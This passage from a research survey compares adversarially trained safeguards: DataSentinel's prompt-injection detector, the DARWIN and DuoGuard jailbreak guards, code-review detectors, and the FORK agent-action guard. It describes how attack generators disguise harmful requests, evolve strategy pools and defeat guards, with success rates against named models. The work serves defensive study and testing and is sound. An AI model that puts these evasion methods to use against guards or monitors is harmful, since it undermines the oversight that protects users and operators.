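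Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier in the same game, which helps separate the effect of the game from that of the secret key. The table gives means over seven tasks, calculated from their results. The missed attacks come from NeuralExec, an existing method that optimises injected text.

| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary training | 72% | 34% |
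| Classifier, trained in the game | 53% | 29% |
| Known-answer detection, no training | 7% | 9% |
| Known-answer detection, trained in the game (DataSentinel) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The game improved the classifier, but the classifier still flagged half of all clean text. Changing the detector's task to repeating a key helped far more, even without training. The last row adds both training and the game, so it doesn't show the effect of the game alone. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained a version without the inner search, which missed many more attacks designed to evade detection than the full version did.

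In the strongest test, DataSentinel's designers optimised the whole text against the finished detector for 50 steps, without access to the key. Across this and two handwritten adaptive attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attacks for six of the seven tasks the application might be performing. The exception was sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. When the hidden task was also sentiment analysis, the detector missed 87%. In that case the attacker can sway the result with positive or negative words alone, so the text contains no instruction for the detection model to follow. Man and colleagues observe that adaptive attacks routinely break defences tested only against fixed ones, so attacks by outside teams would be stronger evidence than the designers' own 50-step test.

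### Guard models and a growing pool of strategies

*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard model against a generator that writes harmful and harmless prompts in several languages. The generator learns to favour prompts that the current guard misclassifies. It is useful largely because it supplies examples for languages with little labelled data. The resulting 0.5-billion-parameter guard did better on English benchmarks than the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3. The two guards also differ in their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

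DARWIN provides a better test, because Qi and colleagues compared versions of the same guard with equal training budgets and numbers of samples. The generator is a small language model with fixed weights and a pool of strategies for disguising a request. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200. New strategies come from public sources, combining and mutating existing ones, and analysing failed attempts. A strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model.

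When a disguise fails, the generator adds another strategy on top of it. A table $T$ records how promising strategy $j$ is after strategy $i$, and each attempt updates it:

$$T(i,j)\leftarrow T(i,j)+0.1\,\big[r+0.5\max_k T(j,k)-T(i,j)\big]$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With 200 strategies, every entry starts at 1/200, or 0.5%. A single success raises the entry to about 10.5%, and rescaling the row to sum to 1 leaves a 9.5% chance of trying the same pair next time. The generator thus adapts quickly to each guard without changing its weights.

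The guard starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds:

1. Draw harmful and harmless prompts from public datasets.
2. Disguise each one up to 20 times, stopping when the current guard misclassifies it. If every attempt fails, keep the last.
3. Ask a separate language model whether the disguised prompt still makes the same request and deserves the same label, and discard it if not.
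4. Train the guard on the disguised prompts and their originals, with equal weight on each.

Harmless prompts go through the same disguises as harmful ones, so the guard can't succeed by classifying every elaborate prompt as an attack. Each round has 500 examples, of which 450 are harmless. All of training includes only 500 disguised attacks.

### Separating the attacks from the loop

In the matched comparison, one version of the guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final, 200-strategy generator. Two others trained against generators that attacked the current guard but never gained new strategies. A fourth trained against a generator whose pool of strategies grew, but the guard's results did not affect the pool or the choice of strategies. The table gives mean detection rates, which Qi and colleagues call unsafe recall, over nine public sets of harmful prompts.

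| Training | Mean detection rate |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

The full loop improved on the original guard by 10.3 points. Training on a fixed set of attacks contributed 4.9 of those points. Generating new attacks against each version of the guard, with the same 200 strategies, added 2.9, and letting the pool evolve in response to the guard added 2.5. The guard trained with the full loop missed 5.0% of prompts, about half the 10.4% missed by the guard trained on a fixed set.

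Growing the pool did not by itself explain the last gain, because a growing pool without feedback did slightly worse than a fixed pool that had all 200 strategies from the start. The number of strategies and whether the guard's mistakes guided their use apparently mattered more than the order in which they arrived.

The overall gain was also uneven. On S-Eval, one of the nine sets, detection rose from 52.0% to 90.0%, accounting for about 41% of the total improvement over Qwen3Guard. YuFeng-XGuard, a guard without this training, scored 92.0% on S-Eval and averaged 89.0% over all nine sets.

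Qi and colleagues list one random seed, so a difference of one or two points in the comparison could be chance. They also give detection rates for the alternative versions without the matching false positive rates, which further limits what the comparison can prove.

Those rates varied widely in their experiment with benign data. PIQA contains everyday practical questions, and the benign part of JBB-Behaviors contains harmless requests used to test whether a guard refuses too much.

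| Training data | PIQA questions passed | Harmless JBB requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful and harmless prompts | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The two reduced versions had higher detection rates than the full guard, but the one with the highest rate also rejected 42% of ordinary practical questions. Disguising the harmless prompts therefore deserves as much attention as disguising the harmful ones. The same would apply to other detectors. For example, a developer could pad and delay ordinary logins as well as password-guessing sessions.

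### Attack families left out of DARWIN's training

Qi and colleagues grouped attacks into families by mechanism rather than wording, and excluded some families from the pool, from the tests that admit strategies to it, and from the guard's training. They then combined 30 strategies from the excluded families with 100 new harmful requests, removed near-duplicates by automatic comparison and manual review, and kept only attacks that preserved the original request.

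| Guard | Attack success rate on excluded families |
|---|---|
| Full loop, when the pool had 50 strategies | 54% |
| Full loop, when the pool had 200 strategies | 26% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the guard | 38% |
| Fixed pool of 50 strategies | 49% |

DARWIN tests its guard on held-out attack families. Compared with a fixed attack pool, a growing pool lowered the attack success rate by 11 points, and adding feedback from the guard lowered it by a further 12. Unlike EVAX, DARWIN has a control that keeps the pool growing and removes only the feedback.

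The test has no control with a fixed pool of all 200 strategies. That version came second in the comparison of detection rates, and a fixed pool of 50 is much easier to beat. The test therefore can't show whether a developer with 200 good strategies needs the pool to evolve. The attack success rates are again reported without each guard's false positive rate.

"Excluded" means excluded from DARWIN's own training. Qwen3Guard, the starting point for every version, may already have been trained on some of these families. This could make all the attack success rates lower than they would be for attacks that were new to the model, but it can't explain the differences between versions.

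The test attacks were also fixed in advance, so they didn't adapt to the guard. To test adaptive attacks from known families, Qi and colleagues ran generators and guards from different checkpoints against each other, with up to 60 attempts per request. The generator with 150 strategies got past the earliest guard 84% of the time. Later guards resisted earlier generators better, which suggests that the guard had not forgotten old attacks, but newer generators still exposed weaknesses.

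The same generator was also tested against the released models of two earlier systems, MAGIC and LSA, which train a chat model together with its attacker. Its attacks succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, even though the models had learned to resist the attackers they were trained with.

Qi and colleagues removed each of DARWIN's sources of improvement in turn and measured how often the generator succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a chat model from Anthropic. Removing the public sources had the largest effect, lowering success from 78.2% to 52.0%. Some of the generator's novelty therefore came from new ideas that people had published. This matters for unseen attacks because a GAN trained only on recorded attacks has no access to such ideas.

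### Populations that attack and review code

Pahwa and colleagues train a detector to review software changes. The generator receives a programming task and a known class of weakness, and writes a change that completes the task but hides a weakness of that class. The detector then classifies the change as safe or unsafe.

They report that with a single generator and a single detector, the game settled on one strategy and both sides stopped learning, even though the detector's training reward kept rising. They therefore keep a population of four generators and another of four detectors. Each is a small set of extra weights added to one shared language model, which makes it practical to run all eight on a single machine. Every 50 rounds, they remove the weakest member of a population, judged by its results and by how much it differs from the others, and replace it with an altered copy of a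 stronger one or a blend of two.

The population also supplies the baseline for reinforcement learning. Two generators receive the same task and code, and the same frozen committee of four detectors scores their changes. Each generator's reward is one minus the committee's average confidence in the right answer. If that confidence is 0.68 for the first generator's change and 0.32 for the second's, the rewards are 0.32 and 0.68. Each reward is the baseline for the other, so the learning signals are −0.36 and +0.36. If a task is easy for both generators, both rewards rise and the shared increase cancels out.

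Whether this reduces noise depends on how similar the two rewards tend to be. If each has variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(R_1-R_2)=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2=2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$$

which is below $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ exceeds 1/2. Pahwa and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60, which predicts 80% of the original variance, and observed 77%. Replacing this baseline with an average over other tasks cost 2.3 points of accuracy on unseen applications.

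### Checking attacks by running them

The validity check for code is unusually strong. Each change must apply cleanly, build, pass the existing tests and complete its task. If the generator was supposed to hide a weakness, an exploit must then succeed against the program in an isolated container. If it was supposed to write a safe change, no exploit may succeed. The generator gets no reward for a change that fails any of these checks. About 70% of changes passed after the generator's preliminary training.

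Pahwa and colleagues used 600 code changes to compare this check with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. Static analysis wrongly flagged 35 (18.3%) of the 191 changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 19 (4.6%) of the 409 exploitable ones. If static analysis had determined the rewards, the generator could have been rewarded for code that only looked dangerous, and the detector would have learned to flag that code.

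The generator also writes safe changes that look suspicious, and it gets a higher reward when the detectors rate them as more suspicious. These changes give the detector difficult benign examples, as the disguised harmless prompts in DARWIN do.

Guard models have no equivalent of running a program to check that an attack works. In a second experiment, Pahwa and colleagues had the generator rewrite harmful requests as jailbreaks, sent them to a target model, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the answer was harmful. This check misses any harmful answers that the classifier fails to recognize.

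### Transfer to unseen applications

In the main experiment, Pahwa and colleagues trained detectors on one TypeScript web application with seven classes of weakness and tested them on four other applications written in Go, PHP and Elixir. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the detection rate and the share of safe changes that the detector accepts. Random guessing would score 50%.

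| Training | Training application | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised, on public examples | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Against a frozen generator | – | 60.8% |
| One generator and one detector | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Independent ensemble of four, no co-training | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Populations of four | 87.0% | 64.8% |

The populations beat supervised training by 13.0 points on the training application but by only 5.5 on unseen applications. Most of the 5.5-point gain depended on a generator that kept adapting, since training against a frozen one gained only 1.5 points. A single adapting pair did only slightly better than the frozen generator. These differences are more reliable than DARWIN's because Pahwa and colleagues repeated the experiment with at least 12 random seeds.

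In the comparison with supervised training, part of the 5.5 points could come from extra computation, because the supervised detector was the starting point for all the others and received no further training. The comparisons with the single pair and the ensemble don't have this problem because they used equal training budgets.

In the terms used for network attacks, Pahwa and colleagues tested new samples and new variants in new applications, but not new attack families. The generator learned new ways to hide known weaknesses, but a person had fixed the list of weaknesses before training. Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that adding a class of weakness requires a new working exploit.

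Making the training data more varied, by adding six applications and five classes of weakness, also raised accuracy on the unseen applications from 64.8% to 67.6%. This gain of 2.8 points is about half of what the whole game added to supervised training. Accuracy rose most for missing permission checks, from 61.7% to 69.0%.

The detector would still raise many false alarms in practice. On the training application, it caught 84% of weaknesses at a 10% false positive rate. If 1% of changes contained a weakness, only 7.8% of its alarms would be real. On unseen applications, it caught 53.0% of weaknesses at the same false positive rate, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real.

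The jailbreak experiment shows the trade-off with false alarms more clearly because it measured both attack success on 1,725 prompts from WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, and refusals on 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Supervised training | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One generator and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Populations, ordinary baseline | 5.9% | 3.9% |
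| Populations, peer baseline | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The trained guards refused safe prompts at nearly the same rate, so the drop in attack success did not come from blocking more prompts indiscriminately. Supervised training provided most of the protection. Training with a single pair added one point, while training with populations halved the remaining attack success rate. The benchmark used fixed prompts, so the table doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the finished guard.

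### How many rounds are worth running

FORK trains a guard that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. The guard and its attacker both improve by rewriting their instructions. Man and colleagues built a cross-checkpoint matrix on the 65 pairs of tasks used in training. The mean attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guard's first update and to 32.7% after the second. Two more updates did not lower it further, leaving it between 32.7% and 37.5%. They deployed the guard from the second update.

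This result comes from a single training run without weight updates. Each pair of tasks counts for about 1.5 points, so the later differences amount to three pairs or fewer. But the early gains are consistent with results from systems that do update weights. DataSentinel's error rates were close to zero after more than two rounds of training, and the denial-of-service detector in *Diff-DDoS* made most of its progress in the first round.

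DARWIN's guard, by contrast, resisted excluded families much better after its 20 rounds than at the first saved checkpoint. This may be because its pool was still receiving strategies from outside, while FORK's attacker could learn only from its own experience on 65 pairs of tasks. If so, developers whose training has levelled off may gain more from adding a new source of attacks than from running more rounds with the old one.
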